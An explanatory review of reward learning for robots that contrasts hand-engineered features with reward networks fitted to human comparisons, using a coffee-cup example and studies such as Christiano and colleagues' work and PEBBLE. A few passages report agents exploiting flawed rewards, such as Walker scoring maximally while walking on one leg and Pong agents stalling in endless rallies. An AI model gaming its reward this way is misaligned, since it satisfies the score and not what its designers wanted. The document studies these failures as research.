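# Learning Rewards from Human Choices or from Hand-Engineered Features, and Why Neither Generalises Easily

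## Reward functions, features and choices

A reward function is a rule that gives a numerical score to what a robot or other agent does, and the agent looks for behaviour that scores highly. Writing the rule by hand is easy when the goal is easy to measure, as with the score in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which it is much harder. The rule has to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. Reward learning tries to infer the rule from people instead. A person demonstrates the task, pushes the robot's arm away from something, or picks the better of two motions, and a program searches for a reward function that would account for what the person did.

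### A cup, a desk and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk. The user wants a short path that doesn't take the cup over an open laptop. Several of the experiments below use versions of this scene.

In this example, the state of the world at any moment is the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup and the laptop. The arm takes an action, such as a motor command, and the world moves to a new state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, from picking the cup up to setting it down. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, so running a policy from a given state produces a trajectory.

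Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy with a high total reward, usually by trial and error. The agent acts, the reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the policy. Given a good model of the arm and the desk, a robot can instead use a trajectory optimiser to search directly for one high-scoring motion. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for an arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table. Both methods need a reward function before they can start.

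Conventions differ on what the reward function scores. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) lists three: the current state, the state and action, or the state, action and next state. The reward of a trajectory is then the sum of the scores of its steps. Scoring the trajectory as a whole is more general, because it can also capture features such as the greatest height the cup reaches, which, unlike the time the cup spends above the laptop, is not a sum over steps.

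### Features and weights

An engineered feature is a measurable property of a trajectory that a designer chose and coded. Two will do for the cup: the metres it travels and the seconds it spends above the laptop. If φ(ξ) stands for the list of feature values of a trajectory ξ, and w for a list of weights, one per feature, the linear reward is

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ).

With weights of (−1, −2), each metre reduces the reward by one point and each second above the laptop reduces it by two. Path A runs straight over the laptop and path B goes round it.

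| | Metres travelled | Seconds above the laptop | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 1.0 | 1.0 | (−1)(1.0) + (−2)(1.0) = −3.0 |
| Path B | 1.6 | 0 | (−1)(1.6) + (−2)(0) = −1.6 |

Path B has the higher reward. Under these weights, a second above the laptop lowers the reward as much as two metres of travel, so a detour is worth making if it adds less than two metres for each second above the laptop it avoids. Path B adds only 0.6 metres.

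These numbers are close to ones researchers use. For the tabletop part of their user study, Tung and colleagues counted how many points of the path lay over fruit, over accessories and over electronics, and measured the path's length. They gave these four features weights of −0.1, −0.1, −2 and −1, then rescaled the weights to unit length. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, chose different features for their coffee scene: horizontal distance to the laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance to a person, and how upright the cup stays.

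A linear reward function restricts only how the features combine, and each feature can involve as much computation as the designer likes. To measure how many seconds the cup spends above the laptop, the software has to find the laptop, work out its outline, and count the time steps at which the cup is inside that outline. Most of the knowledge about laptops is therefore in code that the designer wrote, and the robot has to learn only a few numbers.

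### Asking people to choose

A pairwise comparison is a person's judgement of which of two trajectories is better. The way trajectories are shown varies between studies. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips, and the contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. They could also call the clips equally good or say they could not compare them. Participants in *CRED* saw arrows drawn over a picture of the scene.

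In a best-of-k choice, a person picks their favourite of k trajectories. A pairwise comparison is the case where k = 2. Best-of-n sampling is a different procedure, in which a system generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

Bıyık gives several reasons for asking people to compare trajectories instead of demonstrating them. Steering an arm with many joints by remote control is hard, and people's habits interfere even when the controls are easy to use. He also cites driving research by Basu and colleagues which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do themselves. If so, even a flawless demonstration of their own driving would teach the car the wrong behaviour. However, each comparison carries little information, because it only ranks one trajectory above another, whereas a demonstration supplies an action for every time step. It therefore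 helps to choose the questions carefully. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the computer do this in a simulated driving task, picking each question to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

People do not always pick the trajectory with the higher reward. They get distracted, and some pairs are nearly tied. Reward learning therefore needs a choice model, an assumed formula for the probability of each answer given the reward. For pairs the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

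P(B chosen over A) = exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

For the two paths, exp(−1.6) is about 0.202 and exp(−3.0) is about 0.050, so the probability that the user picks path B is 0.202 / 0.252, or about 0.80. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(R(B)) shows that only the gap between the two rewards matters. The gap here is 1.4, so rewards of 98.6 and 100 would give the same 0.80. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

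Many versions of the formula multiply every reward by a number β, which Bıyık calls the rationality coefficient. With β = 0 the user picks at random, and with β = 3 the probability that the user picks path B rises to about 0.985. The formula implies that people almost never make a mistake when one option is far better, which may be too optimistic. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the probability in the cup example from 0.80 to 0.77 and keeps it from exceeding 0.95, however large the gap in reward.

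To learn a reward, the program takes the person's answers and looks for a reward that makes them probable under the formula. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's actual answer. With weights (−1, −2), the loss is 0.22 if the user picks path B and 1.62 if the user picks path A. In the second case, the fitting procedure will tend to shift the weights towards a smaller penalty for the laptop or a larger penalty per metre. The same calculation works for a linear reward and for a neural network with very many parameters. Some methods for linear rewards return a Bayesian probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best answer.

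### Two separate decisions

Human choices are a kind of evidence about the reward, while features are a way of computing it. Descriptions of this field often present choices and hand-engineered features as alternatives, but a designer can decide separately what to ask people and what to calculate the reward from, and can combine any answer to the first question with any answer to the second.

Earlier methods for learning rewards from human choices used hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues say their method follows the basic approach of Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014), who learned from people's preferences and assumed that the reward was linear in hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues dropped those features and trained a neural network to compute the reward directly from the agent's observations and actions. The network had to learn any intermediate quantities it needed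 during training.

Evidence other than choices is just as varied. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people demonstrate how to carry the cup, and the robot fits weights to features it already has. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treats a push on the arm as information about how the robot should do its task, where earlier controllers had treated it as a disturbance. People can also teach the features themselves. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. From a few of these "feature traces", the robot learns horizontal distance from the laptop as a new feature, which it can add to a reward it is learning from corrections.

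| | People choose between behaviours | People give other input |
|---|---|---|
| Features fixed in advance | Tung and colleagues: weights for path length and for passing over objects, fitted to pairwise comparisons | Merker and colleagues: weights for the coffee-cup features, fitted to demonstrations |
| Features learned | Christiano and colleagues: a reward network fitted to comparisons of short clips | *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*: a laptop-distance feature learned from feature traces |

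Neither distinction in the table is sharp. The simulated robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* learns first from ten demonstrations and then from comparisons. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) uses all three kinds of input named in its title. It uses no predefined features, because a robot arm newly installed on a factory floor is unlikely to have one for, say, the orientation of a chair. The label "fixed" also covers features from several sources. Merker and colleagues note that the features in a linear reward may come from a designer, an earlier round of learning, or a language model given a description of the task.

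Treating the two decisions separately makes failures easier to diagnose. If the arm carries the cup over the laptop, perhaps none of the user's answers concerned the laptop, in which case asking more questions should help. The reward may instead have no feature that depends on the laptop, and more questions won't fix that.

### Four meanings of "generalises"

A reward that fits its training answers is of little use unless it also works on something new. Researchers mean quite different things by "new", and success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the others.

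The least a reward must do to generalise is score new trajectories in the same scene, where the desk and laptop stay in place but nobody has compared the motions. The usual test is to hold back some of the comparisons from training and count how many the reward predicts correctly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran that test and then a harder one, in which they trained a policy on the learned reward and measured its behaviour against the true reward. A reward can pass the first test and fail the second because the held-back trajectories resemble those used in training, whereas a policy seeking high reward may produce very different ones. For example, a reward could rank a hundred ordinary desk crossings correctly and still score a motion that swings the cup behind the user's head far too highly.

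Scene transfer keeps the task and changes the layout, the objects or the dynamics. If the user moves the laptop to the far edge of the desk, clear of both paths, the weights stay at (−1, −2) and the software recomputes the features. The straight path now scores −1.0 and the detour −1.6, so the preferred path changes without any new learning. Tung and colleagues write the feature values as a function of both the environment and the trajectory. This works only if the software can still find the laptop and time above it still captures what the user cares about. A network that takes in raw positions may penalise being above the laptop or being above a particular patch of desk, and comparisons collected with the laptop in one place are consistent with both.

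Task transfer means using what a system learned about the reward for one task to help with a different one. The two simulated scenes in *Asking Smarter Questions* show how much tasks can differ. In the coffee scene, the relevant features are the laptop, the table, the person and the tilt of the cup. In the other scene, the arm carries a utensil past a stove, and the relevant features are distance to the stove, distance to the person, whether the utensil points at the person, and position relative to an overhead rack. The scenes share only distance to the person, and there is no obvious reason why somebody should weigh it equally for a mug and for a knife.

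The retraining test freezes the learned reward, discards the agent, and trains a new agent from scratch on the reward alone. The scene and the task can stay the same. The new agent can fail even if the first one behaved well, because in the method of Christiano and colleagues the agent and the reward network train side by side. People compare clips of the agent's behaviour, and their answers keep correcting the reward while the agent improves. The first agent may therefore have learned from a series of changing rewards, of which the frozen one is only the last. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that if the frozen reward cannot train a new agent, the method has at most learned a policy, and the reward network was only a means of training it. That is enough for someone who needs only that policy in that setting, but training a different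 agent later, perhaps with a stronger algorithm, requires the reward itself to be right. A trajectory optimiser puts the reward to a similar test every time it runs, because it plans each motion from the finished reward and cannot rely on an earlier agent.

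## The case for writing the features by hand

Supporters of hand-written features usually start from how little data a person can give a robot. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) observes that a deep neural network needs a lot of interaction data, which is hard to collect when a person has to watch or steer a robot for every example. The paper therefore assumes that a designer has supplied the features, and its method learns only the weights. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Biyik, Huynh and colleagues) also notes that a reward that is linear in predefined features has a very rigid structure, but that methods with less structure need far more data.

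The cup example shows why a rigid structure reduces the number of questions needed. If the weight on distance is fixed at −1 and the weight on laptop time is −p, then p is the number of extra metres the user would accept to avoid one second above the laptop. Path B is 0.6 metres longer than path A and avoids one second, so a user who never makes mistakes picks path B exactly when p is greater than 0.6. The next question can offer a longer or shorter detour, depending on the answer. If p is between 0 and 4, ten questions that each halve the remaining range determine it to within 4 millimetres. There is still only one number to find with real users, but they make mistakes, so real systems need more questions.

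A designer can also read a list of two or four weights and notice if one has the wrong sign. The weights may carry over to desks that nobody has answered questions about, because the software recomputes the features whenever the laptop moves.

### Updating the weights after an answer

Most work in this tradition uses Bayesian inference to learn the weights. The program assigns a probability to every candidate set of weights and revises those probabilities after each answer.

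In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) choose starting probabilities, called the prior, that are equal for all lists of weights whose length as a vector is at most 1. The limit on length sets a scale, since multiplying every weight by ten would not change how the reward ranks trajectories.

The choice model gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the person's actual answer under each candidate. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. These new probabilities are the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next question.

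Suppose there are only two candidates for the cup: (−1, −2), which describes a user who minds the laptop, and (−1, 0), which describes a user who cares only about distance. Each has a prior probability of 0.5, and the user picks path B. Under (−1, −2), the probability of picking path B is 0.80, as before. Under (−1, 0), path A scores −1.0 and path B scores −1.6, so the probability is 0.35.

| Candidate weights | Prior | Probability of picking path B | Prior × probability | Posterior |
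|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

One answer has raised the probability of (−1, −2) from 0.50 to 0.69. If the user saw the same pair again and picked path B again, the probability would rise to 0.84, assuming the two answers are independent. If the user picked path A the second time, it would fall to 0.41. No single answer eliminates a candidate, so an occasional mistaken answer has a limited effect.

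The same principle applies when the weights are continuous, but a program can't list every candidate, so it usually works with a sample of weight vectors drawn from the posterior.

To maximise expected reward, the robot can plan with only the average weights under the posterior, because when the reward is linear, a trajectory's expected reward equals its reward under those average weights. The answer changed the average from (−1, −1) to (−1, −1.39), so the longest detour worth making to avoid one second above the laptop grew from 1 metre to 1.39 metres.

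### How many questions it takes

Once the answers suggest that p is well above 0.6, asking about a 0.3-metre detour teaches the robot almost nothing. The number of questions a robot needs therefore depends heavily on which ones it asks. According to Palan and colleagues, who reused the simulator, the features in Sadigh and colleagues' driving task were the car's distance from the centre of the lane, speed, heading angle and distance to other vehicles.

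For each question, Sadigh and colleagues' program constructed a new pair of trajectories instead of choosing from recorded drives. It searched for motions that obeyed the car's dynamics and would make an informative comparison. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) contrasts comparison questions, such as which of two manoeuvres is safer, with asking people to rate a manoeuvre's safety from 1 to 10.

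The search maximises the "volume removed" from the set of candidate rewards. In the cup example, an answer of path B cuts the probability of (−1, −2) by 20% and that of (−1, 0) by 65%, before rescaling. With equal priors, the average cut is 42%. An answer of path A would remove 58%. The program scores a question by the smaller of the two numbers, here 42%, and looks for the pair of trajectories with the highest score, so that either answer removes a large share of the volume.

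The same example shows a flaw in this score. If the program showed the user path A twice, both candidates would give each answer a probability of one half, and the score would be 50%. That is higher than the useful question's score, although the answer would reveal nothing. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, notes that later researchers found the volume-removal problem ill-posed and identified cases where it fails. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, a different measure of an answer's value.

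Despite the flaw, volume removal worked well in the driving simulator. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of rounds their algorithm needs, and it approached the desired reward faster than versions that did not choose their questions actively or did not construct them from scratch. They also ran a study with people, and *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) reports that the participants ended up with similar reward functions. Perhaps people largely agree about driving, but four or so coarse features may also capture little of how they differ.

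Palan and colleagues compared how many questions the 2017 method and their own method, DemPref, needed to learn the weights. DemPref first uses a demonstration to make some weights more probable than others, and then asks for comparisons. To measure accuracy, the researchers picked a "true" set of weights, simulated a person's answers from it, and checked how closely the learned weights pointed in the same direction. With one demonstration and 10 questions, DemPref was as accurate as the 2017 method was with 30 questions in the driving simulator, 35 in a lunar-lander game, and 20 in a simulated reaching task for a robot arm.

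A few dozen questions is little data by the standards of machine learning. However, the simulated person's reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features the learner had. The experiments therefore measured how quickly the method finds the right weights when such weights exist, and could not have shown that a feature was missing. When Palan and colleagues moved to a physical robot, each question also took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait.

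### Taking the weights to a new scene

Palan and colleagues also tested whether a reward learned in one scene works in another. They asked 15 people to train a single-armed Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its gripper low. The reward had three features: the gripper's average distance to the goal, average height above the table and average distance to the block.

Each participant trained the robot with two systems. One learned from five demonstrations, which the participant gave by steering the arm with a keyboard. The other, DemPref, learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers then trained a new policy in simulation on each learned reward and ran it on the real robot, rearranging the scene to expose any reward that fitted only the training layout. This is close to the retraining test, because the new policy was trained only on the learned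 reward.

Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use that system again (p = 0.02 for both). The robot trained on demonstrations alone often made no attempt to reach the goal. In several cases the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test layout the block was closer to the robot than in training, and the penalty for passing it outweighed the benefit of reaching the goal.

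Both systems used the same kind of linear reward with hand-written features, so the features alone did not guarantee transfer. The weights also had to be right, and an error in them could go unnoticed until the block moved. Palan and colleagues suggest that comparisons may cope better than demonstrations with poor features and a lack of variety in training, but they left a rigorous test to later work. Their study compared DemPref with learning from demonstrations and included no reward network, so it is not evidence that hand-written features generalise better than learned ones. The instructions also gave the hand-written features an advantage, because participants were told to care about the goal, the block and the height of the gripper, the three things the robot could measure.

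In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023) at Delft University of Technology identified, from earlier research, four preferences people have about how a robot arm carries an object past an obstacle: height above the table, distance to the obstacle, the side on which the arm passes it, and speed. They argued that these preferences are suitable for generalising to new pick-and-place tasks because they are not tied to any particular scenario.

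Turning the preferences into features took some design work. The height feature flattens out near its limits, so a demonstration at 75 centimetres counts for little more than one at 70. The obstacle's influence falls to zero with distance. The speed feature treats motion near the obstacle separately from motion further away, so the robot can learn to slow down as it passes. The planner chooses the path before the speed, because when Avaei and colleagues optimised both together, a reward for going fast led to longer paths.

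The 14 participants taught these preferences by guiding the arm by hand, not by choosing between trajectories, so the study tests the features more than it tests learning from choices. After each demonstration, the program subtracted the feature values of the robot's planned trajectory from those of the person's trajectory and added a fraction of the difference to the weights. If the person carried the tomatoes higher than the robot had planned to, the weight on height went up.

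In the first experiment, participants chose their own preferences, demonstrated them in one layout, and then watched the robot's plans for two others. Most were satisfied with the plans for the new layouts without giving more feedback, and they spent an average of 16.5 seconds interacting with the robot. One participant wanted a particular height that the algorithm failed to capture, and gave three rounds of feedback in the first layout.

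In the second experiment, the researchers told all participants to prefer a path high above the table, far from the obstacle, and on the side nearer the robot. Half of them had their weights trained in the first layout and half in the third. Across the three layouts, the planned path differed from participants' own demonstrations by an average of 14% to 20% of the distance from start to goal. Decoy paths that violated one of the three preferences differed by 23% to 39%.

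Avaei and colleagues also used simulation to compare methods with and without such features. They gave each method the same single demonstration, then moved the start, the goal or the obstacle to make nine new layouts. Dynamic movement primitives, a technique that reproduces the shape and timing of a demonstrated motion, copied the original well but did not reliably keep to the preferences once the layout changed. The feature-based method passed the obstacle on the intended side in all nine layouts and was the only one to keep slowing down near it. The comparison was qualitative and again did not include a reward network, but it does support the narrower conclusion that a robot can adapt a motion better if it records what the motion was like relative to the obstacle than if it records only the motion.

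To use these features, Avaei and colleagues had to tune several parameters by hand, and settings that were good for learning the weights could be bad for planning. Steep features made the optimiser erratic, but for some features a gentle slope kept the weights from growing large enough to balance one another. A strong preference for staying close to the obstacle could produce a plan that briefly hit it.

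### Preferences that a person can read

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* points out that learning a handful of weights makes the result easier to interpret. A user who thinks a two-metre detour is too much to avoid one second above the laptop can say so, and a designer can change the weight without collecting new data.

Reading weights takes some care because their size depends on the features' units. If the software measured laptop time in milliseconds, the same preference would have a weight of −0.002 and might look negligible. A large weight may also have little effect if the feature hardly varies between the available trajectories.

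A symbolic planner allows preferences that are closer to ordinary sentences. It uses predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the world, such as "the fridge is open". The designer lists the predicates and describes what each action requires and changes. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true.

*Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for a simulated robot that sets a table. The task was a hard constraint that every plan had to satisfy, while the user's preferences were soft constraints that the planner should respect where possible but could break if they conflicted with something else. A mistake about the user's preferences could therefore produce an irritating plan, but the plan would still set the table.

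The robot could learn three kinds of preference: whether cupboards and other receptacles should end up open or closed, how many of them it should operate, and in what order it should do the parts of the job. A neural network took in the user's answers to ten pairwise comparisons and, for each kind of preference, predicted one option from a list that people had written.

When the simulated users made no mistakes, the best network identified all three preferences correctly 72% of the time. A simple baseline that picked at random among the preferences consistent with all ten answers did so 90% of the time, so ten perfect answers are usually enough to determine them. At a noise level that Narcomey and colleagues describe as typical, the best network's accuracy was only 22% and the baseline's was 7%. A small vocabulary reduces the number of questions a robot needs, but it can't make up for answers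 that carry little information.

In principle, "leave the cupboards closed" applies in any kitchen whose description includes cupboards, but the study did not test whether the robot behaved well in a different kitchen. It measured only whether the network identified the preferences, and it had no human participants. The method also captures less about trade-offs than the weights in the cup example do. Narcomey and colleagues fixed the costs so that every kind of preference mattered equally, which means the method cannot learn that a user would tolerate an open cupboard if dinner were served in the right order.

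### A complete list with constant meanings

All of these methods assume that there is one set of weights w for which w · φ(ξ) gives the reward the person has in mind, for every trajectory ξ and in every scene where the robot will work. If this holds, a few dozen good answers can narrow down w considerably, and a new layout requires only measuring the features again.

The premise holds only if the list of features is complete. Avaei and colleagues adapted the method of Bajcsy and colleagues for their simulations, but its original features included distance to a person and not the side on which the arm passes an obstacle. To make the robot choose the correct side, Avaei and colleagues had to assume that a person was standing on the other side.

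Each feature must also mean the same thing everywhere. Time above the laptop is a good measure of risk while the laptop is open and running, but the software would count the same number of seconds for a broken laptop waiting to be recycled. The Delft simulations contain a similar case. The imagined user wanted the arm to pass on the near side of the obstacle because the far side had a wall that the robot could not detect. The robot learned a preference for the near side, and it would still go that way on a table with no wall, even if the far side were shorter.

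## The case for learning the whole reward from choices

A user watching the coffee arm may care about things that no designer thought to measure, such as a jerky start, a path over a notebook, or an elbow that swings towards someone's face. If the robot has only two features, metres travelled and seconds above the laptop, it will adjust their weights to fit answers that depended on something else. A reward model is a neural network that takes in positions, speeds or camera images and outputs a reward, without hand-engineered features. If enough of the user's answers depend on the notebook, the network can learn to lower the reward for passing over it.

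People can also judge behaviour that they could neither code nor demonstrate. The standard example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". A designer writing a reward for the flip would have to decide how much rotation, height, timing and landing posture each count, and someone demonstrating it would have to steer joints that do not match a human body. But most people can watch two clips and tell which looks more like a backflip. DeepMind (2017), whose researchers developed the method with OpenAI's, argued that not having to write the goal down in advance also helps with safety, because even a slightly wrong goal can lead to undesirable or dangerous behaviour.

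In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found a goal of this kind in a standard benchmark. Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, earned the maximum score under the benchmark's hand-written reward while walking on one leg. It walked on both legs when trained with a reward model fitted to 200 human comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, and their evidence was video frames rather than a measurement. A designer who had seen the one-legged walk could also have added a feature to rule it out, and some later methods train a network to add such features to a hand-written list. Still, the comparisons corrected the walk without anyone working out what the reward had left out.

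Features can also require hardware. Lee and colleagues cite earlier projects that used accelerometers to detect a door opening and thermal cameras to detect pouring, because the reward depended on those events.

Comparisons can also miss things that matter, because people can judge only what they can see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor torques from their robot tasks because torques do not show up in a video. The network also has to receive the relevant information. In the Delft simulations, the robot could not detect the wall, so a network with the same sensors could not have learned about it either.

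### From clips to a reward

The method of Christiano and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the simulator under its current policy, and the program records its observations and actions.
2. The program cuts short segments out of these recordings and shows a person two at a time.
3. The program adjusts the reward network to fit the answers collected so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the network's output as the reward.

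In practice the steps run at the same time, and the agent doesn't wait for the next answer.

For the third step, the network gives every time step in a clip a reward, and the program adds these up. If r̂ is the network's output, o the observation and a the action, the reward of a clip σ is

R̂(σ) = r̂(o₀, a₀) + r̂(o₁, a₁) + … + r̂(oₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁).

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two totals into a probability P that the person prefers clip 1, and the program minimises the cross-entropy loss

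−[μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P)],

summed over all the answers. If the person picks clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, which gives the same loss as in the cup example. If the person calls the clips equally good, both are one half, and the loss is lowest when the two totals are equal. The program discards pairs that the person could not compare.

Reducing the loss pushes the chosen clip's total predicted reward up and the other clip's down. The strength of the push is one minus the probability the network gave to the person's choice, so a choice given a probability of 0.8 produces a push of 0.2, and one given 0.2 produces a push of 0.8. The choice doesn't indicate which moment in the clip decided it. The network can learn that only from many comparisons in which good and bad moments occur in different combinations.

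In the robot tasks, the reward network was small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. In the Atari video games, its input was four consecutive screen images. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the on-screen score so the network could not read it. They also stopped the simulator from ending an episode when a robot fell over, because an early ending would have given the agent a hint about the task.

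Christiano and colleagues trained three networks, each on a different random resample of the answers, and used the average of their normalised outputs as the reward. This group, or ensemble, also helps the program choose questions. The networks' predictions may be similar for familiar clips but differ for unfamiliar ones, so the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The ensemble serves roughly the same purpose as a sample of weight vectors does for a linear reward. Christiano and colleagues call this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation, and in some tasks the agent did better when the program picked pairs at random.

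### Why people have to keep answering

An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so comparisons of its behaviour give little information about skilled behaviour. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, where the network's output is unreliable. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues therefore collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest throughout training, at a gradually falling rate.

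To test whether this mattered, they also trained agents on rewards fitted only to comparisons from the beginning of training. These agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, which may be why the network learned from the early clips to penalise losing points but not to reward winning them. A program with access to the true score answered the comparisons in this experiment, so human error cannot explain the failure.

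People keep correcting the reward while the agent trains, so the agent's final score measures the whole procedure in the environment where they compared its clips. The score is not yet evidence that the reward would transfer to other scenes or pass the retraining test, which some of the rewards studied by McKinney and colleagues failed.

### Robots, Atari games and backflips

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
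|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to reinforcement learning with the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, but often below reinforcement learning with the true reward |
| Hopper: backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Half-Cheetah: moving on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Enduro: keeping level with other cars | About 1,300 | Level for much of the episode, but confused by changes of background |

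The tasks in the first two rows already have a reward function, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used only to measure its success. The other three rows are new behaviours with no existing reward function, so the researchers could judge them only by watching the agent.

This took little human effort by the standards of deep reinforcement learning. People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, or about 0.1% according to the conference abstract by Christiano and colleagues. For an Atari game, giving 5,000 answers took roughly five hours. At the US minimum wage, that time would have cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

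In two tasks, agents learned better from human answers than from the true reward or answers calculated from it. The contractors who judged Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their answers trained it better than answers calculated from the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores. People tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they taught did better than one trained by the same kind of algorithm on the game's score. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never learned to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

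Each result based on human answers comes from a single training run. The researchers supplied the answers themselves for two of the eight robot tasks and for all three new behaviours.

The robot benchmarks are also weaker evidence against hand-written features than they may seem. Christiano and colleagues point out that the true rewards were all simple quadratic functions of the available measurements, so a simpler reward model would have been enough. The contractors worked from short lists of what mattered. For Walker, the instructions gave priority to moving the robot's centre to the right and used the centre's height as a tiebreaker. A designer could have coded both as features in a few lines. The benchmarks therefore show that a network can recover a designer's criteria from examples. The backflip is better evidence for learning the whole reward from choices, because the same network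 and settings learned it without anyone listing what makes a good flip.

### Reusing old experience

Hundreds of comparisons per behaviour are still too many for someone teaching a household robot. Christiano and colleagues needed that many partly because they used on-policy reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from the current policy's experience and then discard it. These algorithms work well when the reward keeps changing, but they need a lot of experience.

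Off-policy algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. Each entry holds a state, an action, the next state and a reward, and the reward goes out of date whenever the reward network changes. Suppose the coffee arm crossed the laptop before the user had answered any questions, and the buffer recorded a reward of 0. After several answers, the network might give the same crossing −2, but an algorithm that learned from the old entry would still treat it as harmless. Lee and colleagues solved this by recalculating every reward in the buffer each time the network changed.

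PEBBLE also has the agent explore before the first question. For 10,000 time steps, it rewards the agent only for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the states the agent has visited, so it is high in states the agent has rarely been near. When the questions start, the person sees a range of distinct movements instead of random twitching.

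Lee and colleagues first tested PEBBLE with a scripted teacher, a program that answers every question correctly according to the true reward. In three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched the same off-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. Their version of the 2017 method, which used a newer on-policy algorithm, fell short of that algorithm trained on the true reward, despite having up to 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six robot manipulation tasks. In a four-legged walking task, recalculating old rewards improved the results considerably, and the exploration phase improved them further.

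PEBBLE taught Hopper a backflip with 50 human comparisons, while the 2017 method used 900. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2017 robot performed a series of flips and neither team measured the quality of the flips. PEBBLE also needed 50 comparisons to teach a cart to swing a pole and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. The researchers again made the comparisons themselves. They knew how the method worked and what behaviour they wanted, which probably made their answers more consistent than an ordinary user's.

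### Keeping track of what the network does not know

A designer with four features can maintain a probability distribution over four weights and choose each question to narrow it. A reward network with two hidden layers of 64 units has more than 4,000 parameters between those layers alone, and maintaining a full distribution over that many numbers takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, looked for a way to apply Bayesian learning to such networks with less computation.

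Their method, PreferenceEKF, lets the parameters vary in only 200 directions. The program first trains the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and saves copies of its parameters along the way. It then finds the directions in which the copies differ most. If θ* is the final copy and the columns of a matrix A are these directions, every network that the method considers has parameters

θ = θ* + Az,

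where z is a list of 200 numbers. The program needs a probability distribution only over z, and it uses a bell-shaped one with a mean and a covariance.

The method updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Here z replaces the object's position, and each answer is a measurement. The filter compares the answer with the predicted probability p and shifts the mean of z in proportion to the difference. The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), which measures how sensitive the prediction is to the rewards. Because p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an exact tie, 0.16 when p is 0.8 and only about 0.015 when p is 0.985, answers about near ties tend to change the network most. The program can discard each answer after the update, whereas the rival methods in the study retrained on every answer so far.

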